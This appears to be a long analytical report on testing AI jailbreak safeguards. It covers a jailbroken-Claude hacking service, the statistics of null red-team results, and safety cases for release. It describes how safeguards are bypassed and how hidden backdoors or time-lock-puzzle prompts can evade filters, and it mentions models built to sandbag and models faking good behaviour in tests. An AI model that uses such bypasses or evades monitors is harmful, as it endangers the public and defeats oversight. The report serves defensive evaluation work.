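Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says Fable 5 may still give some information in a very small share of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* explains that the classifier recognises the request but doesn't remove the model's ability to carry it out. Fable 5 can still find the flaws in Amazon's report. The 99 percent figure therefore measures resistance to one known technique, and an attacker who changes the technique or keeps retrying may do better.

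The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly even of the version it had ordered off the market. That weakens the argument that the safeguards were generally poor, although it doesn't rule out a serious gap in one place.

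The repair also made Fable 5 block more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic acknowledged this but didn't say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had predicted this damage, because defenders code and debug every day. She and Anthropic were both partly right about whether a repair was possible, since Anthropic could block the technique but defenders lost some useful help.

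Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his department and Anthropic had "worked closely" to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the safeguards it builds in response. It also began forming a team to watch around the clock the main channels for jailbreak reports.

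### A hacking service built on Claude

Criminals have tried to turn jailbreaks into products. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, describes one case found by Cato CTRL, the research unit of the security company Cato Networks. In March 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal who uses the name Trim published six jailbreaks for Claude Opus on a forum. By 21 June, Trim was advertising a service called AI Pentest Checker on the same forum.

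Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, but the same scan can be preparation for a crime if the owner has not agreed to it. Trim's service combined Opus 4.8 with the Chinese model GLM-5 and 14 ordinary scanning tools. Trim said the service could scan a website and produce a report in under 10 minutes, and offered free access to the first 50 testers.

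Customers of a service like this do not have to find a jailbreak themselves, but the seller has to keep it working as the developer updates its safeguards. Expert hours are therefore an incomplete measure of this threat. A better measure would also include how long each jailbreak lasts and how much work it takes to replace.

Trim claimed to have bought a key for using Claude from a reseller on the messaging service Telegram for $4. At that price, a seller could replace 100 blocked keys for $400, if resellers had enough of them. Testers who assume that banned attackers must open new accounts in their own names would overestimate how much protection bans provide.

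Trim also recommended other models for requests that Claude refused. A test of one model can't measure what an attacker gets by combining several, some of which may have weak safeguards. To measure that, testers would have to give one group the protected model along with the usual alternatives, give another group only the alternatives, and compare what the two groups achieve.

The case isn't evidence that anyone broke Fable 5. Trim said one of the service's prompts came from a leaked set of Fable 5's standing instructions, but that prompt went to Opus 4.8. Pliny had published what were supposedly Fable 5's instructions in June, though Mascellino doesn't say whether Trim used that copy. Publishing instructions doesn't in itself give anyone a harmful answer, but Cato says knowing their exact wording helps attackers design prompts to get around them.

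Much of the story also depends on posts by Trim, who as a seller had reason to exaggerate, including when claiming that one of the jailbreaks worked 90 percent of the time. Another forum user confirmed the methods, which is some support, but Mascellino names no victims and doesn't say how many customers paid. The ordinary scanning tools may account for most of the service's usefulness. The case shows that someone tried to sell jailbroken Claude as part of a hacking service, but the harm it caused is unknown.

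### When nobody reports misuse

After Pliny's announcement, Anthropic reviewed recent use of Fable 5 and told SecurityWeek that it had found no evidence of anyone bypassing the safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content. The model had been public for only a few days, which left little time for anyone to develop a serious attack and even less for its effects to appear.

Even long after release, misuse becomes public only if someone notices it, connects it to a model and decides to report it. The victim of a cyberattack sees the malicious program but usually not the conversation in which a model helped write it. A successful attacker has good reason to stay quiet. The developer can search its records, but a prompt that evades its classifiers may also evade its search tools.

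Suppose we initially think there is a probability m that serious misuse has occurred, and that any such misuse would become public with probability d. If there are no false reports, the probability of misuse after hearing of none is

m(1 − d) / (1 − md).

A lack of reported misuse can be almost worthless as evidence or quite reassuring, depending on how good detection is. For example, if the initial estimate of the probability of misuse is 20 percent and only a tenth of cases would become public, a lack of reports lowers the estimate to about 18 percent. If nine-tenths would become public, it lowers the estimate to about 2 percent.

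Developers could estimate part of d by staging misuse. Staff would use known jailbreaks from ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring team, and count how many cases the team caught. If it caught 45 of 50, a lack of reports from the team would be some evidence that misuse through jailbreaks of that kind was rare. It would be weaker evidence about a new technique, which might escape the classifiers and the team for the same reason.

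## What can be inferred when testers find nothing

When a test finds no bypass, as when no misuse is reported, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely it is that someone would have noticed a weakness if there were one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that a red team's failure to identify risks doesn't imply that the risks are low, especially if the team had limited access or resources. But a null result, meaning a test in which nobody found a bypass of the kind sought, usually provides some evidence, and we can often estimate how much.

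### Random attempts and the rule of three

The calculation is easiest when testers draw jailbreaks at random from a fixed collection. If a share p of the collection works, the chance that n independent draws all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) / n.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3.0, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the share that works is about 0.3 percent. If the true share were higher, testers would have found at least one working jailbreak more than 95 percent of the time in a test of this size.

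None of the 1,000 combinations that FAR.AI drew at random for its leaderboard was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The toolkit allows more than 100 million combinations, so with an upper bound of 0.3 percent, the result is compatible with anything from none to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks for each model within the toolkit alone. This bound assumes that the grader detects every universal jailbreak in the sample. If it detected only half, the bound would double to 0.6 percent.

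Generalising beyond the toolkit is much harder. FAR.AI spread its sample evenly over 23 core strategies, so it represents the toolkit well, but as a sample of all possible jailbreaks it contains many variations on a few ideas. If all variations on a strategy succeeded or failed together, the 1,000 draws would be equivalent to only 23 independent ones, and the upper bound would be 12 percent. Even that bound would hold only if the 23 strategies were a random selection from everything an attacker might try, which they aren't.

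*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that gives harmful answers to 1 percent of such prompts has only a 0.5 percent chance of a perfect score. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent the chance is 59 percent, and at 0.01 percent it is 95 percent. A test of this size is therefore nearly useless for detecting rare failures, though it is adequate for common ones.

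A perfect score also sets no upper limit on how often a model fails on other kinds of prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. But the real queries came from ordinary use. A comparison with prompts from real attackers would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

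### FAR.AI's lower bound on cost

FAR.AI uses the rule of three to estimate what an attacker would have to spend on a model for which it found no universal jailbreak. It multiplies the price of one attempt, the number of attempts needed to test a combination, the number of combinations an attacker tries before one works, and an allowance for near-duplicates. Normally, it calculates the number of combinations per success by dividing the number tested by the number of successes, with each success weighted by how reliable it looks. With no successes, the divisor would be zero, so Timm and colleagues use 3.0 instead. For 1,000 combinations, this gives an average search of at least 334 combinations.

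The resulting bound is $14,200. Timm and colleagues interpret it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95 percent confidence, to find a universal jailbreak if one exists. But the calculation bounds the average cost, and some attackers would spend less. If the average search takes 334 combinations, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first 35.

The bound depends on how much FAR.AI tested as well as on how robust the model is. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random combinations without success, the bound for the same model would have been about $142,000. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent would lower the published bound to about $9,200.

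Timm and colleagues also varied how the attacker screens combinations before testing them fully, which moved the bound only between $12,500 and $14,200. The number of requests an attacker uses to confirm a jailbreak matters much more. They tried values from 21 to 441, with a default of 103, and costs rose roughly in proportion. If the bound scales the same way, it could be anywhere from about $2,900 to $61,000. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol remained the hardest to break at every setting.

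The published bound is $14,200 whether an attacker runs all 103 requests on every combination or drops unpromising combinations after 8, which is odd because screening should cost far less. If $14,200 is the cost of running all 103, screening should reduce it to about $1,100, because almost every combination would fail the screen. The bound is also the same for all four models wherever FAR.AI found nothing, although the formula includes each model's own price. It is best read as a rough measure of how far FAR.AI searched, and it can't be used to tell whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

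It also does not cover attackers who do better than random. On Grok 4.5, a combination chosen by FAR.AI's expert was about 12 times as likely to be universal as a random one.

### Hours without a find

A similar calculation applies to bounties and expert tests, which usually measure effort in hours. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, averaging one every μ hours. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−T/μ), which equals 5 percent when μ is about T/2.996. If testers find none in 1,000 hours, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on μ is about 334 hours.

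In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a technique that got all eight answers from the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The average time needed to find one is therefore at least about 570 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work. However, Cunningham and colleagues relied on participants to report how long they had spent developing their jailbreaks, and if participants in a test like this overstate their hours, the bound rises in proportion.

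The bound applies only to attackers like those testers, and it rests on assumptions about how people search that are rarely quite true. For example, the rate isn't constant if testers first need time to learn how a defence behaves. Suppose nobody can break a certain system in their first 20 hours. If 100 people spend 10 hours each on it, none can succeed, so their 1,000 hours are worthless as evidence. If 10 people spend 100 hours each, 800 of their 1,000 hours count. The two tests look the same in a report that gives only the total hours.

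Kaur avoids this assumption by treating an expert's whole campaign as one trial, because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. If ten campaigns of 100 hours each all fail, the upper bound on such a campaign's chance of success is 26 percent. If a hundred campaigns of 10 hours each all fail, the bound is 3 percent, but it applies only to 10-hour campaigns. Neither result is much help in predicting whether an attacker who can search for 1,000 hours will succeed.

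The calculation also treats testers as independent, but many read the same forums and begin with the same ideas. If ten people follow each line of attack and the other nine learn nothing beyond what the first did, 1,000 hours of testing provide only as much evidence as 100 independent hours, and the bound falls from 334 hours to 33.

Differences in skill can mislead even more. Suppose one person in 50 can find a universal jailbreak within 50 hours and nobody else ever can. A group of 20 people has a 67 percent chance of including nobody who can find one. Such a group would find nothing in 1,000 hours, and the bound of 334 hours would be far too high for the people who can. Automated attackers also differ in skill. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which language models tried to break into the same vulnerable computer system. Gemini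 Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85 percent of its runs and GPT-4o mini in 56 percent.

Finally, time spent testing one version of a system may not count towards the next. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that identically trained models can differ in which jailbreaks work on them. In one group of twelve models, average vulnerability ranged only from 46 to 51 percent before correction for the grader's mistakes. A retrained model could therefore keep the same overall score while losing some weaknesses and gaining others, so testers would have to search it again.

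Developers rarely publish enough for readers to make these corrections. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents and found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents described how far the trials depended on one another. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported that 4 of the prompts drew a harmful response, but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

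### How much a null result should change our minds

None of these bounds gives the probability that a universal jailbreak exists. For that we need a starting estimate. As with unreported misuse, Bayes' rule then gives the new probability. If π is the starting estimate that there is a universal jailbreak a capable attacker could find, and β is the chance that the test would miss it, a null result changes the estimate to

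πβ / (πβ + 1 − π).

AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested by December 2025, so 90 percent is a reasonable starting estimate of the probability that a new system has one. If a test that would miss such a jailbreak 30 percent of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to 73 percent. If the miss rate is 5 percent, it falls to 31 percent. The table gives the probability after a null result for other values.

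| Starting estimate | Test misses 5% of the time | Test misses 30% | Test misses 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 90% | 31% | 73% | 86% |
| 99% | 83% | 97% | 99% |

People who agree about a test can therefore still disagree about the system. If the best of these tests found nothing, someone who had put the chance that a jailbreak existed at 50 percent would be nearly sure there was none, while someone who had put it at 99 percent would still expect one. The quality of the test matters to both of them. A test's power, 1 − β, is the chance that it finds a weakness that exists.

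The formula treats a system as either breakable or not. Nearly every system is probably breakable with enough effort, so it is often more useful to ask whether a system is easy or hard to break. The result then also depends on how often the test breaks acceptable systems, meaning those that are hard to break. Kaur gives an example of a test that breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A null result divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, which lowers a 90 percent estimate to 50 percent. If the test instead breaks 85 percent of acceptable systems, a null result only lowers the estimate to 86 percent. A red team's failures may therefore be uninformative even if its attacks usually succeed.

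Kaur calculates the point at which null results from fixed lists of prompts stop being useful. To halve the odds that a model fails at a given rate rather than at half that rate, testers need 138 prompts with no failures if the given rate is 1 percent, 1,386 if it is 0.1 percent, and about 139,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. Using a longer list is therefore an inefficient way to look for very rare failures. One failed campaign by attackers who break 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts with no failures when the given rate is 0.1 percent.

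When testers compare two possible failure rates, finding no failures can be stronger evidence for the lower rate than finding one. A model that fails 1 percent of the time should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and one that fails 0.5 percent of the time about three. Finding none is therefore good evidence for the lower rate, and finding one is weaker evidence for it.

People who search for lost ships and aircraft have long had to reason this way. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Ships listened for its flight recorders' beacons for 31 days without hearing them, and sonar searches in 2009 and 2010 also failed. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they then mapped the possible locations by multiplying the probability of each by the chance that the earlier searches would have missed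 a wreck there. Searchers using this map found the wreck within a week.

*Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) notes that the listening ships had apparently already covered the crash site. If the planners had therefore ruled the area out, they would not have found the wreck.

When a search finds nothing, the target is more likely to be somewhere the search covered poorly, and this applies to jailbreaks as it does to objects lost at sea. Suppose there is a 45 percent chance that a system has a universal jailbreak of a kind its testers know well, a 45 percent chance that it has one of an unfamiliar kind, and a 10 percent chance that it has neither. If a jailbreak exists, the testers would find it 90 percent of the time if it is familiar and 10 percent of the time if it is unfamiliar. If they find nothing, the chance of a familiar jailbreak falls to 8 percent,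 while the chance of an unfamiliar one rises to 74 percent and the chance of neither rises to 18 percent. The developer would then learn more by hiring people with different methods than by paying the same team for another week.

### Measuring a test's power

One way to measure a test's power is to run a positive control with the same testers, methods, time and grader as the real test. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build reference models that could be used to measure power, but that almost none publish the result.

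A small control experiment leaves the miss rate very uncertain. Suppose ten teams attack the weak system and all succeed. The true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, because a team that succeeds 74 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. If one such team then attacks the real system and finds nothing, a starting estimate of 90 percent that the system is vulnerable could fall only to 70 percent.

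Repeating the test helps if each repetition has a fresh chance of success. In the study of AI attackers, a single run by GPT-4o mini would have missed a way past the safeguards 44 percent of the time. Three runs would all have missed it about 9 percent of the time if they were independent.

Breaking the control also has to be about as hard as finding the weakness it represents. Anthropic's automated attacker, for example, got past Opus 4.7's ordinary safeguards, but that didn't show it could find a subtle gap in Fable 5's.

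Researchers have more control over difficulty when they plant the weaknesses themselves. For *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) trained five copies of a small open model so that adding a secret string to any request would turn off its refusals. Twelve teams then submitted their best guesses at the strings, and the organisers scored how harmful each model's answers became.

We can turn the scores into rough detection rates by counting a guess as a success if it moved the harm score at least halfway from the normal model's score to the score with the planted string. Seven teams succeeded on each of two models, six on a third, five on a fourth and only two on the fifth. For the fifth model, a null result from one randomly chosen team would have been very weak evidence, lowering a 90 percent estimate that a string had been planted to 88 percent.

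These rates are probably higher than testers of commercial systems would achieve. The teams knew that every model had a planted string, and they had the models' weights. The two best teams also compared the five models with one another, which a tester of a single product couldn't do. But planted weaknesses aren't always the only ones. On one model, the winning team found a string that worked better than the planted one and had nothing in common with it.

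Estimating a detection rate from an auditing exercise requires several teams. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a single team of auditors who tried to detect models built to underperform on purpose. The researchers couldn't estimate a rate from one team and ten models, and the team couldn't repeat the exercise blind because it already knew the answers.

To plant weaknesses, developers could restore ones they have already fixed. They would then give the altered system to teams that hadn't heard of those weaknesses and count how many teams found them. Old weaknesses are more realistic than invented ones because real testers once found them. For the same reason, they may be easier to find than average, so the test may overestimate the testers' power.

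### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A test can produce no harmful answers even though some of its prompts could have drawn one. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt might draw 999 refusals and then one harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call a prompt's chance of drawing a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They use it to predict failures among many more prompts than they test.

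They measure this probability, p, for each test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), that spreads out the very small values. They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. For many distributions, the points fall close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the highest probability to expect among, say, 100 times as many prompts.

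Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using older Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their wider set of forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt, 72 percent were within a factor of ten, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of thousands on average.

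The method usually erred on the side of caution, underestimating the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. But most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same help. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, still far fewer than a popular chatbot receives.

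In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast how often an attacker will succeed by repeating the same requests. They assume that the chance of success per try varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the share of requests that have still failed after N tries eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−a), where they estimate a from the data. From 100 samples, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

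Variation between requests matters because two models with the same success rate on the first try can have very different success rates after many tries. If every request has a 1 percent chance of success on each try, nearly all will succeed within 1,000 tries. If instead 1 percent of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate will still be 1 percent after 1,000 tries.

Both methods extrapolate from kinds of attack that the researchers have already tried. Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. Their method could forecast how often a million variations on known role-play prompts would work, but not whether someone will invent a better technique.

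### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Software testers also have to decide when to stop looking, and have borrowed some methods from ecology. In capture-recapture, two teams search separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 12 narrow jailbreaks, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's jailbreaks. If its 10 are also a third of all narrow jailbreaks, there are 30 in total, of which the teams have found 18 and missed 12.

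*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) explains how this can fail. When some jailbreaks are easier to find than others, both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low. The teams can't check for this using the lists alone. The method also fails if both lists are empty, because there is no overlap to measure. The standard correction for small counts would then give an estimate of zero jailbreaks, which the empty lists would not justify.

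Another approach uses the methods biologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. *STADS* (2018) applies them to fuzzing, in which a program feeds enormous numbers of generated inputs to software to find bugs. Each kind of behaviour by the software counts as a species. The chance that the next input reveals a new species is roughly f₁/n, where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no error has appeared, this figure is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one, because an error would be a new species.

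In a safeguard test, a species could be defined by which layer blocked the prompt and how much the model had revealed by then. If 20 kinds of response had each appeared only once in 10,000 random prompts, the next prompt would have about a 0.2 percent chance of drawing a new kind. The rule of three gives a tighter upper bound on harmful answers here, 0.03 percent. The number of kinds seen only once is still useful for deciding when to stop, because a high number means the search is still turning up new behaviour.

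These estimates can err in either direction. *STADS* assumes that the chance of finding each species stays about the same during the search, which isn't true when attackers learn as they go. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that when a fuzzer uses its results to choose new inputs, its chance of finding a particular error rises over time. An engineer who relied on the older estimates would stop too early, and might have to search orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

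*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) found the standard estimate too cautious in its tests. Testers relying on it would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping as those using a newer estimate. Testers should therefore check such methods on safeguards with planted weaknesses before using them on jailbreaks.

### Theoretical limits on filters

For some systems, even a very long test might have almost no chance of finding a weakness that exists. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that there can be language models whose harmful prompts no fast filter can recognise. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. An attacker can hide a harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has enough computing time to open and follow,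 but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

In another version, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the result holds even for filters with much more computing time. A red team without the key would presumably find nothing however long it searched, while the attacker could get harmful answers at will.

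A separate theorem covers output filters. Any model can be modified, while staying about as fast, so that no efficient filter can distinguish its harmful outputs from the original model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This applies only when it is hard to judge whether an output is harmful. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Instructions for making a known weapon are usually easier to recognise, so the theorem is less worrying for the filters that developers rely on most.

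These models are specially constructed, and Ball and colleagues accept that their behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which a seemingly theoretical flaw cost more than $60 million. This is a good reason to take the theorems seriously, but it isn't evidence that any commercial model has such a weakness.

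Another objection is that a developer could use a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues answer that somebody would then have to make sure the filter was safe, and that if it was, there would be little reason to use the untrusted model at all. Their answer is less persuasive when the developer trusts its model and worries mainly about its users. Such a developer could run a slow, powerful filter on a small share of conversations, although a faster filter would first have to pick out the ones to check.

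The theorems also assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Developers do have this access, and some already use probes that read activations. If a model had to work out a hidden instruction before following it, a probe might detect the instruction at that point. Timm and colleagues recommend monitors of this kind and say that they can be harder to bypass than filters that read only text. It is an open question whether a probe would catch an instruction hidden in a time-lock puzzle. Researchers could investigate this by building a model that decodes and follows such instructions and testing probes on it.

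## How test results are used to justify a release

After testing a model, a company has to decide whether to release it. A result such as "seven hours to a universal jailbreak" isn't enough to decide this, because someone also has to judge how much harm would follow and how much is acceptable. A safety case is a written argument that makes these judgements. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British defence standard in defining it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

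In the simplest safety case, the developer argues that the model can't help an attacker much even without safeguards. Once capability tests show that it can, the developer needs an argument based on the safeguards.

### AISI's five steps

AISI recommends that developers first write down what their safeguards must achieve and which attackers they must stop. For example, a usage policy typically forbids customers from using the model for cyberattacks. AISI would have the developer restate this as a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. Testers can then show if the safeguards fail to meet it.

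The developer next lists the safeguards it plans to use, though it may keep sensitive details from some readers. It then gathers evidence that they work, with outsiders either running tests or reviewing the developer's own. Because new jailbreaks will appear after release, the fourth step is to plan regular retesting. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough, and writes up its justification. AISI would like third parties to criticise it and the public to see at least a redacted version.

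These steps make the reasoning visible, but they don't define how strong a developer's evidence must be. AISI later worked on that problem with several outside researchers.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete argument for an invented company. The company wants to show that its model, with safeguards on, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, which could be measured in deaths per year or in money.

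The threat model covers only a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. The company therefore needs separate expert evidence that the model adds no serious risk by any other route. Specialists write a set of requests that represents what such a novice would ask.

A red team then tries to get the requests answered. The company scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards) and plots each tester's progress against the time spent. This curve is more informative than a single time to success. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak makes no progress for a long time and then gets all the requests answered at once, while one who needs a new trick for each request advances slowly.

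The curves should underestimate how hard it is for a novice to defeat the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers who are more skilled than novices, have at least the same resources, and are paid large sums if they succeed. Testers shouldn't own shares in the company.

Account bans are tested separately because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't try. Separate testing is easier than testing everything at once, but it could miss interactions, such as the company recognising the same person more quickly after each ban.

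The company next works out how much the extra effort reduces harm. Suppose a novice without safeguards to get past makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after t days without and with safeguards. The same answers give the novice the same chance of success, but they take longer to get. The expected harm per year is

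a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long attackers keep going before they stop. The company calculates this for a world with its model and for a world without it. The difference is the model's uplift, expressed as harm.

Suppose, for example, that novices make 20 attempts a year. Each novice needs 60 answers from the model, can use three a day, and succeeds 10 percent of the time after getting all 60. Without safeguards this takes 20 days, and half the novices keep going that long, so one attempt a year succeeds. Suppose the red team's results suggest that safeguards add 60 days. If only 5 percent of novices would keep going for 80 days, one attempt succeeds every ten years. If one would succeed every 50 years without the model, safeguards have cut the model's uplift from 0.98 successes a year to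 0.08.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that 5 percent of novices would keep going for 80 days. If 20 percent would, there would be a success every two and a half years, and no red team can find out which figure is right. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally better than having no model. They would choose cautious inputs but warn that too much caution would lead to false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

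The argument also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does with customers. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2025 that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A developer would have to check whether this was still true for every new model.

### When the claim lapses

If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) falls almost to zero and the rate in the invented example returns to one success a year. The company in the safety case therefore keeps testing after release. Its testers search the internet for jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets, as an attacker might. If they find that risk is on course to exceed the limit, the company has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

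Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is quick enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example inputs, the yearly rate of harm took three months to pass the limit, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. They call the one-month period arbitrary and leave faster threats as an open question. A skilled hacker might do great damage within days, so the argument suits biological weapons much better than cyberattacks.

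A simple calculation shows how much the speed of repair matters. Suppose a new universal jailbreak appears 60 days after each fix and the developer closes it in 5 days. The system is open for 5 days out of every 65, or about 8 percent of the time. More generally, the share of time it is open is

d / (u + d),

where u is the average time from a fix to the next jailbreak and d is the average time a jailbreak stays open. Repairing each jailbreak in one day would lower the share to 1.6 percent. A developer that still took 5 days would need safeguards that lasted 300 days to do as well.

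Estimates of how long a jailbreak stays usable must include the time before the developer learns of it. If attackers share each jailbreak privately for 20 days and the developer then takes 5 days to fix it, the system is vulnerable 29 percent of the time.

The share of time a system is open can mislead on its own, because the length of each opening also matters. Safeguards that last 60 days and take 5 days to repair leave the system open 8 percent of the time, and so do safeguards that last 600 days and take 50 days to repair. A novice who needs 60 answers and can use three a day gets only 15 in a 5-day opening, and would need four openings over 200 days to collect them all. One 50-day opening would be more than enough. A hacker who needs only two days could use either kind of opening, and the short ones come ten times as often.

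This assumes that the novice can't collect answers before needing them. Someone who knew all 60 questions in advance could ask them on the first day of an opening, but that is harder for a person who learns what to ask only when a step in the laboratory fails.

### Which tests supply which figures

The tests in earlier sections can supply some of the inputs for these calculations.

| Figure needed | Best source | Main gap |
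|---|---|---|
| Effort to find a bypass | Expert red teams and bounties that record hours | Applies only to people like the testers |
| Share of known attacks that work | Automated tests | No information about new techniques |
| Flags raised and accounts lost | Adaptive attacks with bans on, or a separate test of bans | Few published results |
| Time from a fix to the next bypass | Year-round bounties and reports after release | Attackers keep some bypasses secret |
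| Time to notice and close a bypass | Staged misuse and the developer's incident records | Developers rarely publish it |
| Help that each answer gives | Capability tests, and trials with and without the model | Other tools keep improving |
| Number of attackers, their persistence and the damage they would do | Expert estimates | No safeguard test measures these |

Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose that an independent organisation publish how many jailbreaks are found in each model, how severe they are and how long they take to fix. Outsiders could then estimate how much of each year a system is vulnerable to jailbreaks.

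The last row of the table is the hardest to fill. If experts expect 20 attempts a year and there are 200, the expected harm is ten times the estimate. A developer can avoid part of this problem by claiming only that its safeguards reduce the harm by a certain percentage. The number of attempts and the damage from each success cancel out of that ratio, which is 90 percent in the example above. But the developer still has to estimate how long attackers would keep going, and a 90 percent reduction may not be enough if the original risk was very large.

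### Rival standards for a release

No developer has published a safety case as complete as the invented one, and people disagree about what a simpler standard should require.

Anthropic justified releasing Fable 5 by saying that testers had found no universal jailbreak, that layered safeguards were meant to keep any bypass either narrow or very hard to find, and that monitoring was meant to catch successful attacks quickly. It concluded that the risks were comparable to those of models already on sale. Developers can meet this standard, and it focuses on attackers who need many answers. But a developer that tests less can more easily report that nobody found a universal jailbreak. The comparison with existing models also becomes easier to pass whenever a competitor releases a poorly protected model.

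FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with the AI Security Leaderboard, requires safeguards good enough that no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed types reliably gets a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that failing to meet the standard is inexcusable because other developers already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments require the standard when they buy AI systems and use it to decide which models need closer testing.

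Passing is much weaker evidence, as FAR.AI says. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, and the tests covered only chat, not agents. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's automated attacker had completed 57 percent of its short hacking tasks against that model. FAR.AI also found none for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but on 3 August Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten that model to help with cyberattacks.

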